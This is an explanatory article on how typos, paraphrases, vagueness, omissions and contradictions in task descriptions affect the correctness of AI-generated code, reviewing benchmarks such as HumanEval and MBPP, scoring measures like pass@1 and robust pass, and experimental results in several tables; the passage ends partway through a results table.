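# How noisy or imprecise task descriptions affect the reliability of AI code generation

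## Task descriptions, their defects, and how generated code is judged

AI code generation is the use of a language model to write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. These instructions, called the task description, state what program the system should write or change. In program synthesis, the older field that studies the automatic construction of programs, people mostly specified a program through logical constraints or sample inputs and outputs. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) instead used a short English description with two or three examples at most. English is easier to write than logic but also easier to get wrong. People misspell words, choose vague ones, forget requirements, contradict themselves and sometimes state something false, and a language model can still turn a description with any of these defects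 into a program that runs.

One small task shows much of what can go wrong. It comes from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection that Austin and colleagues built, and asks for a program to "sort a given matrix in ascending order according to the sum of its ...". A matrix here is a list of rows, each a list of numbers. The rows of `[[1, 2, 3], [2, 4, 5], [1, 1, 1]]` add up to 6, 11 and 3, so the program should return `[[1, 1, 1], [1, 2, 3], [2, 4, 5]]`. In Python, `sorted(M, key=sum)` does this in one line.

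### From description to program

A language model writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the description and the code so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave their model, Codex, the opening of a Python function and let it continue until it began something new, such as another function or a class.

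A model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same description can yield different programs. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Newer systems often generate reasoning before the code. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and it can look through a whole project before editing. The existing code may hold useful hints, but it shows what the program did before, which may not be what the user wants now.

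The intended program starts out in somebody's head. Only three things carry information about it: the description, any examples that come with the description, and the hidden tests. Hidden tests are tests that the system does not see, and the evaluator runs them afterwards to decide whether the code does what it should. The system has to manage with the description and the examples. (Outside research there are often no hidden tests at all, just a user who notices the mistake or doesn't.)

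### Hidden tests and pass@1

A test runs the program on some input and compares the output with the right answer. Researchers once scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues argued against this because many different-looking programs do the same thing. In the matrix task, a dozen lines of nested loops that swap rows until they are in order can behave exactly like `sorted(M, key=sum)` and share almost no text with it.

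The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program that the model generates passes all the tests. Differences between two such scores come in percentage points, so a fall from 96% to 87% is 9 points. Since chance affects which program comes first, Chen and colleagues estimated the score from many samples. For each task they generated n programs, counted the c programs that passed, and computed

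pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the probability that a random draw of k programs contains nothing but failures, so pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k works. The average over all tasks is the model's score. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n.

The choice of k can greatly affect measured reliability. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 for that task is 0.3, while pass@5 is about 0.92. Pass@5 suits someone who already has the tests and can discard the programs that fail. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, chose pass@1 because it reflects what a developer gets by accepting the first suggestion. They also used greedy decoding, so each model produced one program per task and pass@1 was the percentage of tasks it solved.

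A program can pass a task's tests without being correct. Another MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Austin and colleagues noticed that none of its three tests uses a string that contains the character more than twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence also passes. The matrix task has a similar gap. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) prints it with all three of its examples, and none of them has two rows with equal sums, so the way a program orders such rows doesn't affect its score.

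### One task in six versions

Let I(d) be the set of all programs that meet the requirements in a description d. If the description is accurate, this set includes the intended program. Programs that give the same output for every input count as one program, even if their code differs.

Even the clean matrix description allows more than one program, because it doesn't specify how to order rows with equal sums. Python's `sorted` keeps those rows in their original order, but a program that ordered them differently would fit the description equally well. The difference probably doesn't matter, so the table covers the clean description and five damaged versions of it without considering ties.

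| Version | Description | Programs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "sort a given matrix in ascending order according to the sum of its rows" | Smallest row sum first |
| Typo | "sort a given matrix in ascdcending order according to the sum of its rows" | Smallest row sum first |
| Vaguer words | "arrange a given matrix in ascending order according to the total of its rows" | Smallest row sum first |
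| Requirement left out | "sort a given matrix according to the sum of its rows" | Smallest row sum first, and also largest row sum first |
| Two conflicting orders | Sort the matrix in ascending order of row sums, with the largest sum first | None |
| False statement | Sort the matrix in descending order of row sums | Largest row sum first; the intended program does not fit |

Akli and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to generate the typo, the vaguer words and the missing requirement. Each is a mutation, a controlled edit that introduces one kind of defect into a clean description. The tests stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the change in the text. The version with two orders imitates the contradictory rewrites in *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025). In one of them, the task is to get the n smallest items of a dataset "but return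 one item only".

The typo is an example of surface noise, which covers changes that leave the meaning intact and I(d) exactly the same, such as typos, synonyms, paraphrase and broken formatting. Whether an edit is surface noise depends on its effect on the meaning, regardless of its size. Mistyping "row 2" as "row 3" changes only one character, but it isn't surface noise because the description now asks for a different program.

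In a vague description, broader words replace precise ones, but every requirement remains. The version in the table is a mild case because "total" is a synonym for "sum", and "ascending order" makes clear that "arrange" means "sort". Replacing "sum" with "size" would be more ambiguous, since the size of a row could be its sum, its largest entry or its length. Whether vagueness enlarges I(d) therefore depends on what the rest of the text makes clear.

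Omission leaves out a requirement, so several different programs fit the description. Many papers call this underspecification or incompleteness. Without the word "ascending", both `sorted(M, key=sum)` and `sorted(M, key=sum, reverse=True)` are in I(d), but only the first passes the hidden tests.

The most important distinction between defects is whether they change the set of programs that fit the description. Surface noise does not, so a system that understands the text despite the noise faces the same task as before. Omitting a requirement enlarges the set, so a system can understand the text perfectly and write a program that meets every stated requirement, yet still produce the wrong one. If two programs fit equally well and nothing favours either, even the best reader cannot expect to choose the right one more than half the time.

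In practice, there is usually a reason to favour one of them. Ascending order is Python's default and the common convention, so a guess will probably be right for this task. But following convention can also produce the wrong program. If the description lost its whole second half and asked only for a matrix in ascending order, the obvious Python program would be `sorted(M)`. This differs from the intended function because it compares rows by their first entry and looks at later entries only to break ties.

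A contradiction consists of two statements in the description that no program can satisfy together, so I(d) is empty. Any program the system writes must disregard part of the text, and only one way of doing that passes the hidden tests, which still come from the clean task. Low scores on contradictory descriptions therefore need careful interpretation, because a program can follow one of the two instructions exactly and still fail. This happens when the description asks for matrix rows in both increasing and decreasing order of their sums, the clean task asks for increasing order, and the program puts the largest sum first.

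An inaccurate description states something false about the intended program. In the last row of the table, I(d) has a valid member, but it is not what the user intended. The description is well formed and complete, and a user with a different purpose might have written it, so a reader cannot detect the error from the wording alone.

Examples help with all of these defects because they are a second source of information about the same program. Adding the example from the beginning of this section to the version without "ascending" rules out the descending program, because the example's output lists the smallest sum first. Adding it to the false version makes the description contradict itself, which at least makes the error visible. Akli and colleagues note more generally that sample inputs and outputs often encode the constraint that a mutation deletes from the text.

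How much an example restores depends on the example, though. For the description that lost its second half, the first two of the three MBPP examples don't help, because `sorted(M)` gives the same output as the intended program on both. Only the third, with the rows `[5, 8, 9]`, `[6, 4, 3]` and `[2, 1, 4]`, distinguishes the two programs, because `sorted(M)` puts the row that starts with 5 before the row that starts with 6, which has a smaller sum.

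Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out and writing down what a program should do, named these defects decades ago. Larbi and colleagues trace them to Bertrand Meyer's 1985 catalogue of the "seven sins" of specification writers, and to a 1998 standard from the engineering body IEEE under which good requirements are unambiguous, complete and consistent. Their own definition is similarly strict, treating a description as incomplete unless it defines the response to every class of input in every class of situation. By that standard, almost any one-sentence description is incomplete, and so is the clean matrix task, which doesn't specify how to handle ties or an empty matrix. The experiments use "omission" more narrowly, to mean the loss of a requirement that the clean version had.

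### Five collections of test tasks

Most of the evidence rests on five benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with tests. Their descriptions differ a lot in form.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 handwritten Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each task description consists of the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring, a short comment on what the function should do. The docstring generally includes examples, though their number and format vary. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, a version with more tests, because the original relies on a handful of manually written tests for each task.

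MBPP has 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, usually with a one-sentence description and three tests. The original prompts included all three tests as examples, so the model could see the tests used to judge its code. Other researchers can show all, some or none of the tests, and how much a missing word in the description matters depends on that choice. Austin and colleagues asked for descriptions clear enough for a person to write the program without asking questions, but they found that some were ambiguous or lacked detail, and produced an edited set of 426 tasks.

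*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It uses the full problem statements, with sample inputs and outputs. Thousands of contestants had already tested the wording of these statements. The benchmark grades programs on unseen tests, about 17 per task, and excludes problems that accept several correct answers.

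SWE-bench Verified uses tasks from whole software projects rather than single functions. In the original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), each description is the text of a real issue (a bug report or feature request) from the code-hosting site GitHub. The system also receives the project's code and must produce a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. The description includes examples only if the person who reported the issue provided them. The hidden tests come from the developers' own fix, so some may be overspecified, meaning they require a detail the description never states. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after professional developers had checked them. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), each task received three annotations to confirm that its specification was clear and its tests were valid.

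SWE-bench Pro also uses whole projects, with larger changes. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), each description has three parts: a problem statement that people have expanded, a list of requirements, and an interface section for tasks that create or alter classes and methods. Input-output examples are not a standard part. The benchmark's creators based the requirements on the tests to remove ambiguity, so the list, which an ordinary bug report lacks, narrows I(d) towards the programs that the tests accept.

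## Experiments with typos, synonyms, paraphrases and broken formatting

Surface noise allows the simplest experiment on task descriptions. A researcher misspells or rewords the descriptions in a benchmark, runs the model on both versions and compares the scores. Since the task stays the same, any loss comes from the way the model handles the text. (This assumes that the noise really does preserve the meaning, and automatic tools for adding noise often get that wrong.)

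Published experiments report score losses ranging from zero to nearly the whole score. Most of this variation comes from how researchers counted failures and how heavily they altered the task descriptions, with less coming from differences between models.

### Worst-case scores

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark for this kind of experiment. It applies more than 30 automatic edits ("transformations") to HumanEval and MBPP. Ten alter the docstring by adding typos, swapping letters, capitalising letters at random, misplacing spaces, changing the tense or inflection of words, inserting or substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The others rename the function or alter code the user has already written.

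One MBPP task asks for a function to "find all words which are at least 4 characters long". The typo version has "ar leasy 4 characters", and the synonym version asks for words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". The typos are surface noise, but the synonyms arguably aren't, since no programmer would call a string a chain. Five annotators compared 150 noisy texts with their originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly the same for 90% of the texts.

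Small changes to a prompt could make a model's code wrong. One original MBPP description reads, in broken English, "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not". InCoder, an open code model, wrote correct code for it. Translating the description into German and back produced the cleaner "see if all numbers differ from each other", but InCoder then wrote `!=` where it had written `==`, which reversed every answer. In another case, the researchers only changed a function's name from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`. CodeGen, another open model, had removed the lowercase letters under the original name, but under the new one it converted the whole string to lowercase.

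To measure this fragility, Wang and colleagues made s noisy versions of each description and counted a task only if the model solved it from all s of them. They call the result robust pass. With greedy decoding it is a simple share:

RP_s@1 = (tasks solved from every one of the s noisy versions) / (all tasks).

With sampling, the model writes n programs for each version. Let rc be the number of rounds, out of n, in which the programs for all s versions are correct. Then

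RP_s@k = 1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks. This is the pass@k formula with rc in place of c.

A model can have a small average loss and a large worst-case loss. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with five noisy versions, and the model solves 80 of the tasks from clean descriptions. Of those 80, it solves 60 from all five noisy versions and fails the other 20 on just one version each. The model then succeeds on (60 × 5 + 20 × 4) / 500 = 76% of the noisy descriptions. This is an average loss of 4 points, which is what a user should expect to lose by writing one noisy description. But robust pass, the share of tasks the model solves from all five versions, is only 60%, a loss of 20 points.

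More versions make the gap wider. For their main docstring score, Wang and colleagues pooled all ten transformations with five random seeds each, so a single failure among 50 attempts disqualified a task. If a model had an independent 99% chance of success on each attempt, it would get through all 50 only about 61% of the time. (Real failures cluster on the same tasks, so this is just an illustration of how strict the measure is.)

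By this measure, the largest CodeGen model, with 16 billion parameters, fell from 30.5% to 12.8% on HumanEval, or from 50 tasks to 21, a relative drop of 58%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the benchmark's creators, breaks the loss down by transformation. Translation into another language and back lowered the score by 20% on its own, and typos lowered it by 38%.

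Noise also turned failures into successes. On the benchmark's second measure, which counts changes in both directions, the same model's results changed on 58 of the 164 tasks. In roughly half of these, the model failed on the clean description but succeeded on at least one noisy version. A good part of the apparent damage is therefore instability, because some tasks are so close to the limit of the model's ability that almost any change in the text can make it succeed or fail.

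### Paraphrases and GitHub Copilot

The same pattern appears with real code and careful human paraphrases. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on Codex. They took 892 Java methods from 33 open-source repositories, removed the body of each one, and had Copilot regenerate it from the first sentence of its documentation, then from a paraphrase of that sentence. Four of the researchers wrote the paraphrases by hand, looking at both the sentence and the code. The team used the projects' own tests to check whether the generated methods worked.

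The paraphrase led to different code in 408 cases (46%). The median difference in those cases was about 30% of the code's tokens. The researchers ran each description only once in each setting, so randomness in Copilot's output may account for some of these differences.

Correctness changed much less. Copilot produced 112 passing methods from the original sentences and 122 from the paraphrases, so on average the rewording helped slightly. But only 98 methods passed with both wordings, while 14 passed only with the original and 24 only with the paraphrase. These 38 methods are 28% of the 136 that passed with either wording, which is the source of the "±28%" in the paper's abstract. That figure is easy to misread as a fall in correctness. The result depended on the wording for about 4% of all 892 methods.

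Mastropaolo and colleagues also checked two automatic paraphrasing tools by hand. One, a language model called PEGASUS, changed the meaning of a quarter of the sentences. The other, which translated each sentence into French and back, changed the meaning of 12% and returned another 11% unaltered. Researchers who use such tools without checking the paraphrases will count some results as robustness failures when the task itself had changed.

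### Which variations cost most

Random edits may not resemble what people type. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which kinds of variation do. They drew up 25 categories from 43 papers on the robustness of language models and their own experience. They then surveyed people in industry, research and open-source development, including 52 respondents who had used language models to write code. The respondents saw an example of each category and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether it could occur in practice.

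Eighteen categories remained after the survey. Synonyms got the most support, with 96% of respondents answering "yes", while repeated words and swapped neighbouring words barely qualified at 50%. Respondents rejected several kinds of noise that earlier robustness studies had used, such as a random symbol in the middle of a word or a word with its letters fully shuffled. The percentages measure how many respondents found a variation plausible, not how often it occurs, which the survey didn't ask. Most respondents (45 of 52) also thought that several variations could occur in one description. The three combinations they named most often all included a keyboard typo.

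The researchers built a tool to apply the 18 variations and the three combinations to HumanEval and MBPP, and corrected its output by hand. The corrections mattered most for synonyms, because only 21% of the tool's synonym edits to HumanEval looked natural. One of the others changed "odd" numbers to "queer" ones. Six open models then wrote 15 programs per description. The table shows the average pass@1 across the six models for the most harmful variations and, for comparison, two nearly harmless ones.

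| Variation | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean description) | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Space inside a word ("func tion") | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Rephrased sentence | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Keyboard typo ("writr") | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Missing letter and keyboard typo | 30.2% | 45.5% |
| Question instead of instruction ("Can you write…") | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Wrong verb form ("if numbers sort in ascending order") | 31.7% | 45.3% |
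| Missing "a" or "the" | 31.2% | 47.0% |
| Extra capital letter ("WRite") | 31.5% | 47.1% |

No variation lowered scores by more than 3 points on average. Synonyms, the category that practitioners found most plausible, lowered them by less than one point on both benchmarks. The question form caused the largest drop for a single model, taking InCoder from 19.7% to 15.6% on MBPP. The average losses of 4.8% to 6.1% reported in the paper's abstract are relative losses for the question form alone. Across all variations, the average loss was about 0.9 points on each benchmark.

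Some scores also rose. StarCoder, for example, scored half a point higher on HumanEval with stray capitals in the prompts. A half-point change in either direction is probably chance, so the smaller losses in the table are hard to interpret.

A single repeated word can still make a model fail. A HumanEval task asks how many distinct characters a string has "regardless of case", and StarCoder solved it by converting the string to lowercase first. When the description had "it it" instead of "it", StarCoder left out the conversion. Chen, Li and colleagues recommend phrasing requests as instructions instead of questions. The averages support this for the six models they tested, all small by current standards.

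### Changed code and wrong code

Other experiments increase the noise gradually and measure how much the code changes. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of noise. They introduced typos by replacing characters with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, and they replaced words with synonyms, in each case raising the share replaced from 0 to 1 in steps. For paraphrases, they had a language model reword the task and sorted the results by how much of the original wording was left. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote code from each text five times.

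They compared the programs through their syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure as nested parts, such as a comparison inside a loop inside a function. The similarity score depends on how many edits turn one tree into the other, and it runs from 0 for completely different programs to 1 for identical ones.

With typos, similarity fell quickly until about 60% of the characters were wrong, by which point the text is unreadable, and then levelled off near 0.3. Synonyms reduced similarity much less, with a noticeable drop when the first 10% of words changed and a slow decline after that. Even with every replaceable word replaced, similarity ended just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and stayed above 0.6 for Gemini. Paraphrases showed the same pattern as synonyms, an early drop followed by a slow decline.

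Paleyes and colleagues make clear that these curves measure how much the code changes, not whether it is correct. The nested loops and the one-line program have very different trees, although both solve the matrix task. InCoder's slip from `==` to `!=` barely alters the tree but makes every answer wrong. The curves do indicate how much unfamiliar code a developer may have to read after rewording a request, which is a real but separate problem.

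Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, compared programs by their behavior rather than their text. For 900 Java tasks, they replaced words in the description with others that a language model treats as similar, and tried the reworded descriptions starting with those closest to the original. They stopped when the new program's output differed from that of the program generated from the original description. When they measured distance by the number of changed words, the output first differed at about 1.1 changed words on average for Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon.

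That number sounds worse than it is. It is a worst-case measure, like robust pass, because a description has many possible one-word changes and the search stops at the first one that alters the program's behaviour. Some replacements also change the task, since the neighbours of "character", for example, include "protagonist". A program that behaves differently from the first one isn't necessarily wrong, because the first one may have been wrong.

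Complicated tasks were more sensitive to changes in wording. The more separate paths the reference solution had, the smaller the change needed to alter the generated program. This held for all four models and every measure of distance that the researchers tried. However, the models are old (the newest is Gemini Pro 1.0), and the experiment does not show whether current models behave the same way.

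### Memorised tasks

The discussion so far assumes that the model gets the task from the description. If its training data included the task and its solution, the model may need only enough of the text to recognise them.

Paleyes and colleagues tested this with three sets of tasks. The first had 20 well-known tasks from the contest site LeetCode, which were almost certainly in the models' training data. The second had 20 LeetCode tasks from March 2025, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The third had 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote, such as simulations and games. Code for the old LeetCode tasks changed least under noise. Similarity fell below 0.5 for the new LeetCode tasks only after noise had altered half of the text, but for the researchers' own tasks it did so after noise had altered just 10%.

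Memorization probably explains part of this, but the tasks in the third set are also open-ended, so each has many good solutions. Even two runs on the same clean text had a similarity of only 0.7. The old and new LeetCode tasks make a fairer comparison because they come from the same site and are written in the same style.

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, made that comparison with tests instead of syntax trees. They gave five models 20 old and 20 new LeetCode tasks with typos, deleted words or a missing end. At a noise rate of 0.3, the models lost 5% of their original score on the old tasks and 49% on the new ones. Beyond a rate of 0.7, they solved none of the new tasks in 900 attempts but still solved old ones 122 times. Four researchers who looked at samples thought no person could solve any of the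 coding tasks beyond a rate of 0.5.

Some of these successes can't be explained by the models reading the task description. All five models solved a task whose entire remaining text was "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The original task was to reverse the digits of an integer, and nothing in the fragment suggests that. Sendyka and colleagues also wrote a new task that resembles a famous one. The famous task is to find the single median of two sorted arrays taken together, while the new one is to find the separate medians of two arrays that may not be sorted. All five models returned code for the famous task, even though the new description contained no noise that mattered.

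The 49% figure does not isolate the effect of typos, because two of the three kinds of noise, deleted words and missing endings, remove requirements. Each task also had only two or three tests. But the researchers treated the old and new tasks the same way, and the gap between them is too large for these problems to explain. Memorization can hide most of a model's sensitivity to bad text. This matters for the rest of the evidence because HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so models may have memorized them.

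### Typos and broken formatting with newer models

Akli and colleagues report correctness figures for newer models. Their formatting mutations include typos, broken brackets, damaged indentation and garbled example blocks. In one HumanEval task, the closing bracket in `List[int]` became a round one and a parameter name lost a letter. The table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, for all ten models.

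| Model | HumanEval, clean | Change on HumanEval | Change on MBPP | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2% | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3% | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | −3.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6% | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
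| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | +1.8 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4% | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | −3.0 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The largest loss was 3.7 points on HumanEval and 1.6 on MBPP, and several models improved. The average loss across the ten models was about 1 point on HumanEval and less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models lost points. On HumanEval, GPT-5-mini had the best score on clean prompts and one of the larger losses, while CodeLlama-7B had the worst score on clean prompts and lost no points.

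Single cells are weak evidence because HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so GPT-5-mini's 3.0 points amount to five tasks. Even if all five changed in the same direction, a split that uneven would occur one time in sixteen if either direction were equally likely. Akli and colleagues also made just one noisy version of each task, so their figures average over typical noise and don't measure the worst case. They acknowledge that memorised solutions may make models look more robust than they are on HumanEval and MBPP. LiveCodeBench helps by regularly adding new contest problems, though only those newer than a model's training data are a real safeguard.

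*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied word-level noise, such as typos and split or merged words, to HumanEval. Qwen-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs. One wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but isn't valid Python.

This failure is real, but it has little to do with misunderstanding the task. In HumanEval the prompt is the beginning of a Python file, and a model that simply continues the file will tend to copy its style, including its broken words. Wang and colleagues did not add noise to docstring words that also appear as names in the code. The scores on clean prompts are also suspiciously low. In the table above, an older Qwen model of the same size, specialised for code, reaches 85.4%. The test set-up probably suited these models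 badly even without noise.

Romanou and colleagues also tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but only on multiple-choice questions. The most harmful kind of word-level noise lowered their scores by an average of 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively, with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Noisy text can therefore hurt strong models, but it is unclear whether they would lose as much when writing code, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and leaves no room to work out what the text meant. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on these questions only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

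These tasks are all small and self-contained. *RealSWE* (2026) studies coding agents working in whole projects, and varies the writing style of a request separately from the information in it.

### Why the results disagree

Strict scoring explains the large early losses better than weak models do. InCoder, with 6 billion parameters, was tested in two of the HumanEval experiments. Its score fell from 15.2% to 6.7%, a loss of more than half, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but only from 16.1% to 15.2%, a loss of about one-eighteenth, in the one by Chen, Li and colleagues. Both experiments used typos, swapped letters, stray capitals, misplaced spaces, synonyms and rewording. Chen, Li and colleagues corrected unnatural edits by hand, which must have helped, but the main difference is that Wang and colleagues required success on every noisy version, while Chen, Li and colleagues took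 the average.

Within the CodeGen family, larger versions had higher robust pass, mostly because they solved more tasks to begin with. Relative losses exaggerate the weakness of weak models. InCoder's 21% loss from the question form was 4.1 points, while GPT-5-mini's 3% loss from formatting noise was 3.0 points.

The amount of noise matters at least as much. The clean matrix description has 71 characters, and its formatting mutation garbles one word. Typos at a rate of 0.3 would replace about 21 characters, which is unrealistic for human typing. Noise at such rates also removes meaning, because once "sum" and "ascending" are unreadable, a reader can no longer tell from the text which program to write.

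In two experiments on different models, light noise lowered average scores by fairly similar amounts, around one point or less, at least on public benchmarks that the models may partly remember. This average loss is the relevant figure for a developer who types one request with a typo in it and reads the result. A company whose product receives the same request in thousands of wordings has more reason to care about robust pass, because some of its users will choose a wording that fails. Rewording a failed request is also worth trying if there are tests to check the result. In the Copilot experiment, a second wording raised the number of methods with at least one passing version from 112 to 136, although a second attempt with the original wording might have solved some of the extra 24 too.

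## Experiments that blur, remove or contradict requirements

Unlike a typo, an edit that deletes or contradicts a requirement changes the task described. When researchers made such edits to HumanEval and MBPP but kept the original tests, the drop in scores ranged from about one point to more than 70. The drop depends mainly on how much of the description the edit destroys and whether another part, usually an example, contains the same information.

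### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory rewrites

Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of the tasks in both benchmarks. The instructions defined each defect and gave rules and an example. Under these rules, an ambiguous description had to have several plausible readings, and GPT-4 could not make a description incomplete by cutting the text off at random.

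Five researchers then independently read every version and judged whether a real user might have written it and whether it contained the intended defect. They rated 85% of the versions as natural and 93% as containing the intended defect. The team corrected the rest by hand and repeated the review until the reviewers accepted every version.

One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism, a solid with the same triangle at both ends. Given the clean description, a model wrote a function that computes the area of the triangle and multiplies it by the length. The incomplete version omitted the word "triangular", and the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This works for prisms in general, but a caller who has only the triangle's measurements can't use it directly. The ambiguous version described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the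 resulting function returned the area of the triangle without multiplying it by the length. The contradictory version asked for both a computed result and a written formula, and the function returned both.

The table shows pass@1 for the seven models, in percent.

| Model | HumanEval: clean | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory | MBPP: clean | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
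| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 | 31.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 43.8 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 14.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 | 37.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
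| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |

Fewer than half of the losses in the table clearly fall within the 20-to-40-point drop that Larbi and colleagues give as their summary. On HumanEval, losses averaged 22 points for incomplete descriptions and 27 for ambiguous ones, which fits that range, but contradictory descriptions led to losses of 33.5 to 77.5 points, with an average of 61. On MBPP, most losses from incomplete and ambiguous descriptions were below 20 points (18 and 17 on average), and losses from contradictory ones averaged 25.

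The large losses from contradictions are weak evidence of how well the models read, because the tests accept only one way of resolving the conflict. One HumanEval task asks for the length of a string. The contradictory version says that the function returns text and forbids Python's `len`, so a program that follows it returns `"3"` and fails because the tests expect `3`. Other supposedly contradictory versions are consistent but describe a different task. For example, a task that swaps upper and lower case became a request to capitalise the small letters and leave the capitals alone. A program that follows this request turns "Hello" into "HELLO", but the tests expect "hELLO".

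Most of the wrong programs ran without crashing. On HumanEval, at least 95% of GPT-4's programs ran in every condition, but the share that ran and gave wrong answers rose from 24% with clean descriptions to 54% with incomplete, 65% with ambiguous and 89% with contradictory ones. These failures are worse for a user than crashes because they are harder to notice.

Larbi and colleagues classified 3,114 errors from crashed programs written by the largest models. About 83% were TypeErrors, which Python raises when, for example, a caller passes a function the wrong number of arguments. Incomplete descriptions produced 37% of the TypeErrors, ambiguous ones 29%, clean ones 22% and contradictory ones 12%. The researchers conclude that each defect produces a characteristic failure: structural errors for incompleteness, code that runs with the wrong logic for ambiguity, and inconsistent names and values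 for contradiction. The counts best support the link between incompleteness and structural errors. Contradictory descriptions produced 23% of the NameErrors and 20% of the ValueErrors, but clean descriptions produced about 30% of each.

### One requirement at a time

Akli and colleagues made smaller omissions, each removing a single explicit constraint, such as a numeric limit, a sorting rule, a condition on the input, the behaviour in an edge case or the output format. A second language model checked the resulting descriptions and found that 85% to 89% of them, depending on the benchmark, lacked exactly one requirement. The vague versions often use less informative function and parameter names as well as broader words. The table gives the change in pass@1, in percentage points.

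| Model | HumanEval: omission | Vagueness | MBPP: omission | Vagueness | LiveCodeBench: omission | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | −7.9 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −15.3 | −12.2 | −7.9 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −14.6 | −6.7 | −8.9 | −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | −14.7 | −11.6 | −6.8 | −2.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Codestral-22B | −14.1 | −7.4 | −8.7 | −2.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
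| CodeLlama-34B | −9.1 | −6.1 | −8.2 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | −10.4 | −3.7 | −7.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −12.2 | −1.3 | −10.8 | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | −9.7 | −7.3 | −5.1 | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.7 | −6.7 | −8.9 | −2.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

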